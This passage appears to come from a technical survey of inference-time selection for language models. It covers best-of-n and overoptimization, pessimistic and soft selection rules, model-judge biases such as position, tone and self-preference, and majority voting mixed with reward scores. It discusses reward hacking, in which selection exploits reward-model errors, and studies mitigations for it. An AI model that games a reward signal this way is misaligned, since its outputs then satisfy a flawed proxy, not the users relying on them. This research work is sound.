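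Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replace all three measures. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the pick beats an ordinary draft, with ties counting half. The reward model's error is the share of pairs of ordinary drafts that it puts in the wrong order, and a pair counts half if the reward model or the true reward, but not both, scores its two drafts equally. For coverage, they fix a multiple M (unrelated to the number of comparisons) and add up the comparator's probability in excess of M times the model's. Under these measures, best-of-n with the right n matches the best possible procedure up to a logarithmic factor.

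The conclusion changes because a rare draft can affect average quality much more than win rate. The hard cases for average quality involve drafts that the model seldom writes but that have a very high true reward. A draft's win rate cannot exceed 100% however good it is, so missing a few excellent drafts barely lowers the overall win rate. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that the two results do not formally contradict each other.

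Sriraman and Block have good reasons to prefer the win rate. Most evaluations of open-ended writing only establish which of two drafts is better, and reward models learn from such comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten would also change the squared error without changing any pick. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse the picks are. A selector whose picks are slightly better than ordinary 60% of the time and disastrous 40% of the time has a win rate of 60%, but the average quality of its picks may be terrible. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee good average quality.

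Which of the two results to rely on should therefore depend on how much harm a bad pick would do. For a writing tool whose user can discard a poor paragraph, the win rate is a sensible target, and there is little reason to abandon best-of-n. For unsupervised medical advice, average quality matters more, so the case against best-of-n carries more weight. Under either result, n still needs to be chosen carefully, and it can't be calculated from either paper because both give worst-case guarantees with unspecified constants.

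### Capping the number of drafts

The simplest protection is to stop at a moderate n. One can find it by testing a sample of prompts with a trusted gold score, and a single large pool per prompt is enough for every smaller n. Sort the N drafts from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If one drew n of them at random, the draft in position i would be the top scorer with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

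where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With sixteen drafts and n = 4, the best-scoring draft wins 25% of the time and the next one 20%. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities gives the expected quality of best-of-4 without any new drafts. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used an estimator of this kind.

The same cap applies to every prompt, but the number of drafts at which quality starts to fall may differ between prompts. Huang and colleagues stress that in practice this number may be unknown for a particular prompt. Since the gold score usually changes slowly near its peak, it makes sense to choose a cap on the low side, which also takes less compute.

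### Choosing less greedily

Other rules keep the large pool but do not always take the top draft. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top N/M drafts, rounded up, where N is the pool size and M is a fixed setting. With M = 16, the rule takes the best of 16 drafts, one of the top 4 out of 64, or one of the top 63 out of 1,000. It never multiplies a draft's probability by much more than M, so a larger pool does not make it more selective.

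In the example with one odd draft per 1,000, this rule picks an odd draft at most about 1.6% of the time, and its expected gain levels off near 1.1 standard deviations however large the pool. Best-of-64 gains slightly more, 1.2, but best-of-1,000 loses 0.5. The rule therefore protects against drawing too many drafts, but there is little benefit in drawing a very large pool. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this protection is not needed, because M needs tuning just as n does.

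Soft best-of-n picks each draft with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the draft's score. This is the formula for sampling tokens at temperature T, with scores in place of logits. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at very high T it is close to a uniform random choice.

The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues uses straight lines instead of exponentials. It gives each draft the weight

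w = max(0, (r − λ)/c)

where c sets the degree of caution. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw N drafts and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the N weights average exactly 1.
3. Go through the drafts and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

A draft that scores below λ is never picked. Above λ, a draft's chance of being picked rises in proportion to the difference between its score and λ. The table shows these chances for a pool of four drafts with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

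| Rule | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Pessimistic rule, c = 1 | 58% | 33% | 8% | 0% |

The soft and pessimistic rules treat an extreme score very differently, although they look alike here. Suppose 999 drafts have standard normal scores and one faulty draft scores 14. With T = 1, soft best-of-n picks the faulty draft 99.9% of the time, because exp(14) is about 1.2 million. The pessimistic rule with c = 1 picks it about 1.5% of the time. In a large pool without the faulty draft, the two rules are similarly selective, and their picks average 1.0 and 0.8 points above the mean, respectively. Soft best-of-n is therefore a weak defence against the errors that large pools expose. Huang and colleagues cite a related earlier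 proof that exponential weights can miss the best possible guarantee at every setting.

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with exponential weights over all 8,192 drafts. Even with this softer selection, the peak gain grew slowly with the number of training comparisons, in the same way as under best-of-n.

Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-8,192 on drafts from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to ordinary drafts on GSM8K and on MATH, which has harder problems. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

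| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 points for MATH, so most of the differences could be chance. The clear exception is OASST on GSM8K, where the pessimistic rule raised accuracy from below that of ordinary drafts to about the same level. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned its caution setting but kept n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block conclude that best-of-n with a well-chosen n usually does better than the rule, or does as well with fewer drafts. The answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and the theory of Huang and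 colleagues predicts little advantage for their rule in such cases. A task with many degrees of quality would test the rule better.

### Adjusting the scores

One can also keep the rule of taking the top draft and change the scores. Regularized best-of-n subtracts a penalty for drafts that are unusual for the model, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable there. A simple version ranks drafts by

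r + b × log p

where p is the probability the model gave the whole draft and b sets the size of the penalty. An overrated draft then wins only if its score makes up for its improbability.

This penalty depends heavily on length. A draft's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so at an average of −1 per token, a 400-token draft has a log-probability of −400 and a 300-token draft has −300. Even at b = 0.01, the longer draft loses one more point than the shorter one. A length-based variant instead computes the penalty from the token count. This takes less computation and works when the model's probabilities are unavailable, but it cannot detect a strange draft of normal length, and it can introduce its own length bias.

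Ensembles use disagreement among several reward models as a warning. Coste and colleagues scored each draft either by the lowest score any model gave it or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. In a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues, both rules nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. However, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

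Much of this limit comes from errors that the members share. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, and that each member's score adds a shared error and an individual error, each with a variance of 0.5. A single member's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and using it to pick the best of sixteen drafts gains 1.25 standard deviations. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the individual errors to 0.1, which raises the correlation to 0.79 and the gain to 1.40. An unlimited number of members would raise the gain to only 1.44, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. Taking the lowest score does not help with that error either, because members who all overrate a draft by the same amount do not disagree about it.

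## How model judges compare drafts

A general-purpose language model can judge drafts without being trained on human preferences. A developer gives it instructions, the prompt and one or more drafts, and it replies with a verdict. The developer can change the criteria by adding a sentence to the instructions, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons and new training. However, the verdict can depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as which draft comes first.

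### Three formats

In pointwise judging, the model scores each draft in a separate call, often with a short explanation, and the highest-scoring draft wins. Because each call includes only one draft, the order of the drafts cannot affect their scores, but ties are common.

In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two drafts, labelled A and B, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. A program can then select one winner by running a knockout tournament, or by comparing every pair and either counting wins or fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

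Listwise judging needs only one call, which returns a winner or a ranking, but the judge must distinguish all the drafts in a single long input. Giving each of sixteen drafts a turn in every position takes sixteen calls. *Time to REFLECT* also found that accuracy dropped when there were more alternatives.

The table shows the work needed for sixteen drafts.

| Method | Calls | Drafts read in total |
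|---|---|---|
| Listwise, one order | 1 | 16 |
| Pointwise | 16 | 16 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 |
| Every pair, one order | 120 | 240 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 | 480 |

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid about $7.28 for 1,000 pairwise verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5. At that price, a knockout among sixteen drafts takes 15 comparisons and costs 11 cents, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 and costs $1.75. Longer drafts would cost more. The knockout isn't necessarily faster, because each of its four rounds can't start until the previous one finishes, while the 240 comparisons can all run at once.

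### Errors and circular verdicts

Suppose a model judge prefers the best of sixteen drafts to any rival 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. In a knockout, the best draft has to win four matches in a row, which happens only 41% of the time. If the judge compares every pair instead, the best draft can lose a few matches and still finish first. When the other fifteen drafts are equally good, the best draft wins 12 of its 15 matches on average, each rival wins about 7, and the best draft finishes first about three times in four.

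Repeating a comparison is less useful with a model judge than with people. A vote among three annotators helps because they make different mistakes. But when Lukassen and colleagues sent exactly the same pair twice, the five 2026 models they tested gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time on a set of varied user requests, so a model that gets a pair wrong will usually get it wrong again.

Pairwise verdicts can also be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The result of a knockout between the three then depends entirely on the draw, because the draft left out of the first comparison always wins. If A and B meet first, for example, A wins and then loses to C.

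Random error alone can make a judge's pairwise verdicts circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is right 80% of the time, the three verdicts form a circle, in one direction or the other, in 16% of cases. If the three drafts are equally good and the judge in effect picks at random, the figure is 25%.

A judge with no random error can produce circles too, if it weighs several criteria. Suppose it prefers whichever draft is better on at least two of three:

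| Draft | Rank for accuracy | Rank for clarity | Rank for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Comparing drafts in pairs can produce a circle. For example, draft B can beat A on clarity and depth, C can beat B on accuracy and depth, and A can beat C on accuracy and clarity. Each draft wins once, so a separate rule has to break the tie. Pointwise scores always produce an order without circles, but only because the judge has already combined the criteria into one number for each draft.

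### Does the order of the drafts still matter?

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described three biases of model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judges tended to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves. The paper also made model judges popular, because it reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's more than 80% of the time. Later researchers identified more biases, and a 2025 benchmark called CALM collected twelve.

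Lukassen and colleagues applied CALM's tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They asked each judge to compare two answers, changed one thing that should not matter, and checked whether the verdict changed. Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no visible reason, so they also sent each original pair twice and subtracted the changes that occurred between those identical runs.

The table shows what happened when they swapped the two answers, as a percentage of verdicts.

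| Judge | Changed after the swap | Changed on plain repetition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 41 | 4 | 37 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges, at least when they are instructed to ignore order, as they were here. The last two judges still give conflicting verdicts in 15% of pairs when the answers are swapped, but mostly because their verdicts are unstable. Conflicts could be more common in a real pool, because drafts from one model may be closer in quality than these answers, which came from training data that paired a preferred response with a rejected one.

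Older open models are likely to do much worse as judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks one answer with probability p in either order, independently each time, it contradicts itself in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is never more than half. These judges chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time.

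Testing a judge on two identical answers can miss an order effect if the judge is allowed to declare a tie, since a tie is the obvious verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran such a test on five judges from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no preference for either position, even for GPT-4o. But order did affect GPT-4o's verdicts when the answers differed. When Soumik showed it different answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, its share of ties rose from 4% to 21%.

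### Padding, citations and tone

Lukassen and colleagues also added padding, invented citations or an emotional tone to one answer in each pair. They tested each change on the better answer and on the worse one, because a judge biased against citations looks more accurate when the worse answer has one. The table shows how often judges chose the answer labelled better, including the median for the five 2026 judges.

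| Change | Judge | No change | Worse answer changed | Better answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding | 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Citation | 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone | 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding and citations, while the newer judges marked answers down for both. They penalized citations heavily enough to prefer a worse answer over a better one that had them. Tone had the largest effect. Sad, angry and fearful rewrites of the better answer lost far more often than cheerful ones.

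These results do not show that the judges cannot recognize a good answer. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, wrote the altered texts, and nobody checked with human readers whether the better answer was still better afterwards. In the tests of tone, both answers were correct, and the worse one was only less clear and coherent, and often written in slang. Many readers would prefer that slang to an angry rewrite such as the maths solution that begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, which also suggests that the texts differed in more than tone.

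The citations have a similar problem. One added quotation attributes to Nelson Mandela a comment on the last stage of a bird's growth. A judge may be right to mark an answer down for that, and the experiment cannot show how it would treat a real and relevant source. Until someone tests that, a developer whose drafts differ in whether they cite sources should check which ones the judge picks.

### Why two studies disagree about length

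Soumik's results on length seem to contradict these. His judges compared a short answer with an expanded version of it, which was usually almost three times as long and added elaboration without new facts. Subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one gives a score between −1 and +1:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
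| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Three of the five judges clearly favoured longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward concise ones. Its score reflects a net difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs, which could be chance. The judges also took content into account. When Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, they preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

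Differences in design explain part of the conflict. Soumik's two answers were meant to be equally good, so even a slight preference for length could decide the verdict. In the padding test of Lukassen and colleagues, one answer was clearly better. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 points to the longer answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time, a score of +0.20 on Soumik's scale. But if the shorter answer leads by 3.5 points on quality, the bonus reduces its win rate only from 97% to 96%. A test with answers this unequal can easily miss a moderate preference for length.

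This doesn't explain why the 2026 judges chose the better answer less often when it was padded, since a judge that favors length would have chosen it more often. Either the length or the wording of the padding must have counted against it. The judges' prompt told them to ignore length, and the padding was repetition, such as "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1". Soumik used a minimal prompt and less repetitive expansions.

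The studies also tested different models. GPT-4o is the only judge in both, and length had little effect on it in either. Its length score was close to zero in Soumik's test, and padding lowered its accuracy by only two to four points in the other. Changing the prompt can also shift a judge's preference. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, its length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model judge favours long or short drafts without testing it with the prompt it will use.

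Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments. He compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, had a score of +0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, the first four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The human figure is rough because one annotator was Soumik and the two agreed on only about half the pairs. The judges' preference for markdown was much weaker for creative writing than for technical answers.

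### Favouring one's own work

When a strong model picks its own answer, that answer may be better than the others. Researchers therefore cannot measure self-preference by counting how often a judge chooses its own answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured judges' preference for their own answers by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models that were not under test scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in such pairs and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not include its answers. To avoid mistaking guesswork for fairness, they analysed only judges that picked the better of two clearly unequal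 answers at least 80% of the time.

More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. The measure of equal quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. Some "equal" pairs therefore probably contained a real difference that a good judge could detect. In a check on difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

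Awuni and colleagues measured family preference, the extra support that a judge gives to answers from other models by the same developer, without having to score quality. A Qwen judge might choose Qwen's answers more often than those of other families because Qwen's answers are the best, so the researchers compared its support for them with the support that the same answers received from the other three judges. The answers are identical, so their quality cancels out.

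| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected preference | Preference without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 8 points | 0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3 points | 6 points |

Qwen and Yi favored their own answers by the same amount, but Yi's answers were weaker, so Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair in the uncorrected figures. After correcting for answer quality, the average preference was 6.7 points. In a knockout among sixteen equally good drafts, this would raise a lone draft's chance of winning from 6% to about 10% if it came from the judge's family.

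When one model wrote all the drafts, any bonus a judge gives for authorship applies to every draft and doesn't change their order. But the drafts still differ in how predictable they are, and a judge might favour the most predictable. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, text from the judges' own model family was about twice as predictable to them per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, and the experiment didn't test whether judges favour the more predictable drafts by a single model.

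### Judges that return probabilities

A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Given two drafts, it might return 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Most of these models are language models that developers have retrained for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues tested the seven ordinary judges alongside eight typed decision models that companies and individual developers had released only weeks earlier.

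The main advantage of typed decision models is their low cost. The median 2026 judge cost 37 times as much and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation first. Comparing all 120 pairs of sixteen drafts in both orders would cost about 1 cent with Jev, a typed decision model, and 5 cents with the most expensive of the eight. Either costs less than one knockout tournament judged by Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the varied user requests, the typed decision models chose the preferred answer 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 72% to 80% for the 2026 judges.

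Typed decision models are more biased overall than ordinary judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts beyond chance. Several also favored an answer when told that most people preferred it. This claim changed 6% of verdicts beyond chance for the ordinary judge Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two typed decision models built from it. A pipeline should therefore remove votes and ratings before passing drafts to a typed decision model.

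A judge's probabilities show which of its verdicts are unreliable. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. One can therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. However, an emotional tone in the better answer reversed about half of even the most confident verdicts. Models also differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. One called Solar Decide gave its verdicts an average probability of 90% but was right only 67% of the time.

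### What the repairs achieve

Asking the judge in both orders is the most common fix for position bias, but a second verdict does not by itself make the pick more accurate. Suppose a judge that must always name a winner is right in both orders for 70% of pairs, wrong in both for 10%, and contradicts itself for the other 20%. Asking once, in a random order, gives the right answer 80% of the time. Asking twice and choosing at random when the verdicts conflict also gives 80%. The second call shows which pairs are uncertain, which is useful if another judge can then settle them. Otherwise, randomizing the order in each comparison removes the systematic advantage of either position without a second call.

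Judging a pair of drafts in both orders is more useful when the judge gives probabilities instead of plain verdicts. If a judge gives a draft a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average of 0.65 favours that draft, whereas two plain verdicts would have cancelled out. For the eight typed decision models, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance.

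Soumik compared several repairs on 400 pairs with human verdicts. A judge using the rubric scored five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of model verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
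| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

The rubric alone did little, but using it and asking in both orders helped three of the judges. Some of that gain may be useless for picking a winner. Asking in both orders produces more ties, and people had called 24% of the pairs ties. Llama and Flash may therefore have matched more human verdicts without recognizing more of the better answers. Claude's gain is more convincing because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

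A second set had 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal. Asking about each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score, by up to 11 points. Soumik counted conflicting verdicts as ties and ties as errors, so the drop reflects how often the judges contradicted themselves more than how often they would have picked the wrong answer. Having Claude reason before giving its verdict raised its accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87%.

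Judging each criterion separately goes further than a rubric, and Yang and colleagues report that it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. But when Lukassen and colleagues asked typed decision models a separate question for each of six criteria, irrelevant changes reversed about as many verdicts as before. An emotional tone lowered an answer's ratings on all six criteria, and more on accuracy and relevance than on creativity, so asking separate questions did not isolate the effect of tone.

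A panel of different judges, like a group of annotators, helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. The 2026 judges often made mistakes on the same pairs. When an emotional tone reversed one judge's verdict, it reversed another's on the same pair 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict did not change. The choice of members also matters, especially for pools of drafts from several models. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

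A reference answer gives the judge something to check a draft against, which should help most when the judge could not solve the problem itself. It is less useful when several drafts are correct. In the tests of tone, both answers reached the official result, so comparing them with that result would not have shown which to choose. An open-ended request may have no single correct answer, and a judge given one good example might favour the drafts that resemble it.

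## Choosing by votes and checks when answers can be right or wrong

Many maths questions and programming tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. For these tasks, a selector only has to find one right draft, if the model wrote one, rather than rank the whole pool.

### What the pool contains

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one draft in the pool is right. If the drafts for a problem are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that n drafts include a right one is

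coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, sixteen drafts include a right one 81% of the time. At p = 1% the figure is only 15%, and it takes 69 drafts to reach 50%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose half of a model's drafts are right on one problem and none are right on another. The average p is 25%, and the formula gives 99% for sixteen drafts at that value, but the model will never solve more than one of the two problems. Researchers therefore estimate coverage for each problem and average the results. For each problem, they draw a large pool of N drafts, count the c right ones, and compute the chance that k drafts picked at random from the pool include at least one right draft, which is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k). If three drafts in a pool of ten are right, two random drafts include a right one 53% of the time.

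In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one draft, rises with the number of drafts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, the coverage of the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one draft to 57% with 10,000.

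Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct draft, often grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of drafts. This is probably because the model's chance of success varies enormously between problems, so each tenfold increase in drafts lets it solve problems on which it succeeds about a tenth as often.

Some of this coverage may come from lucky guesses, since a maths draft counts as right if its final answer is right. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school maths problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer, and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. That is reassuring for this model, but weak evidence about a tiny model that makes 10,000 attempts at harder problems.

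The 56% figure also depends on the benchmark's tests to identify the successful attempts, and a developer with a new bug may not have a test that detects it. The paper's cost comparison has the same limitation. In that comparison, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the benchmark for $10.80, and one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

Without such tests, most of the extra coverage did not lead to correct selections. When Brown and colleagues increased the pool from 100 to 10,000 drafts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from majority voting, a reward model or a mixture of the two rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues say in one place that these methods level off at about 100 drafts and in another at several hundred.

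Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a stronger model in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They drew 100 drafts per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks. Coverage averaged 91.9%, but majority voting reached only 72.2%, slightly above the 68.4% for a single draft.

### Why votes level off

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, succeeds when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most drafts are wrong. If 30% of drafts are right and the wrong answers all differ, voting over many drafts will almost certainly select the right answer.

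This changes when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 30% of drafts give the right answer, 35% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are spread across many other wrong answers. The table shows what happens as the number of drafts grows, with ties broken at random.

| Drafts | Pool contains the right answer | Vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 16 | 99.7% | about 40% |
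| 100 | almost 100% | about 27% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 2.5% |

A vote among sixteen drafts is more accurate than a single draft because the scattered wrong answers almost never win. With more drafts, though, the most common wrong answer's small lead over the correct answer decides the vote. If the correct answer had that lead instead, a vote among 1,000 drafts would be right about 97.5% of the time.

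As the pool of drafts grows, the vote on each problem settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems where that answer is right. Drawing thousands more drafts may turn up rare right answers and raise coverage, but those answers don't get enough votes to win.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that a vote weighted by quality can stay wrong however many drafts one draws, even if every score is exactly accurate. Suppose a fully right answer scores 1 and appears in 20% of drafts, while a half-right answer scores 0.5 and appears in 50%. The half-right answer then wins the vote because it receives an average of 0.25 points per draft drawn, compared with 0.20 for the right one. Best-of-n would pick the right answer if it appeared in at least one draft.

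### Combining votes with scores

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, and best-of-n fails when the reward model overrates a single bad draft. Several methods combine voting with reward scores, so that an answer needs both votes and a good score.

The simplest method is the weighted vote, which adds up the reward scores of all drafts with the same final answer. But a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero point, and where the zero falls can change which answer wins. Suppose six drafts give the right answer and score −1 each, while two give a wrong answer and score −2 each. The totals are −6 and −4, so the wrong answer wins despite having fewer votes and lower scores per draft. Adding 5 to every score changes the totals to 24 and 6, so the right answer wins.

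Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, propose a method that uses only the order of the scores:

1. Draw N drafts and score them.
2. Pick m drafts from this pool at random, allowing repeats, and note the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 10,000.
4. Return the answer that won most often.

The repetition takes almost no computing time because the model writes no new drafts. In effect, the method weights each draft's vote by its rank. With N = 16 and m = 4, the top-scoring draft wins 23% of the random groups, the second 19% and the third 15%. If the second and third drafts give the same answer and no other two drafts agree, the shared answer wins with 34% of the votes to the top draft's 23%.

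The groups have to be much smaller than the pool. If the group size m equals the pool size N, the top draft appears in about 63% of the groups and wins every group it appears in, so the method always gives the same answer as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m near the square root of N or chose it with a statistical rule, and the two options performed similarly.

The method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three language models and two reward models. The table shows the percentage of right answers with 128 drafts from Qwen2.5-3B, the GRM reward model, and m set by the statistical rule.

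| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths | 66.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

Badly placed zero points could explain the weighted vote's collapse on CommonSenseQA, although the paper does not test this. In other cases the weighted vote does about as well as Majority-of-the-Bests. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different reward model on MATH500, both methods scored 62.9%, 11 points above best-of-n.

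Majority-of-the-Bests does worse than best-of-n in two situations. If a wrong answer wins most of the groups, the method returns it nearly every time, while best-of-n sometimes returns a right one. If right drafts are rare but the reward model reliably scores them highest, small groups will often contain no right draft.

Best-of-Majority, the method of Di and colleagues, uses the vote only to drop answers whose share of the drafts is below a threshold. It then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward-model score, which in their experiments was the average over all drafts with that answer. Like regularized best-of-n, it relies on the idea that reward models are least reliable on output that the writing model rarely produces. In the example of the popular mistake, both leading answers would remain, and the choice between them would depend on the reward model.

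In theory, setting the threshold at three quarters of the right answer's share of the drafts keeps the method's performance from getting worse as the pool grows. But users don't know that share, and a threshold set too high removes the right answer on the hardest problems. For instance, a threshold of 1.5% usually removes an answer that the model reaches only 1% of the time.

On MATH-500, with 500 drafts per problem from Qwen3-4B, best-of-n solved 83.6% of the problems and majority voting solved 86.4%. Best-of-Majority solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Its largest lead over majority voting is one percentage point, or five problems, at a threshold identified as best only from the results. The evidence for Best-of-Majority is stronger on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Best-of-n tended to get worse there as the number of drafts grew from 100 to 2,000, a case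 of overoptimization, while Best-of-Majority with at least 200 drafts stayed ahead of both simpler methods.

### Agreement without a common answer

For programs and summaries, which have no common answer to count, minimum Bayes risk selection replaces exact agreement with similarity. It picks the draft i with the highest value of

(1/n) × Σ_j u(y_i, y_j)

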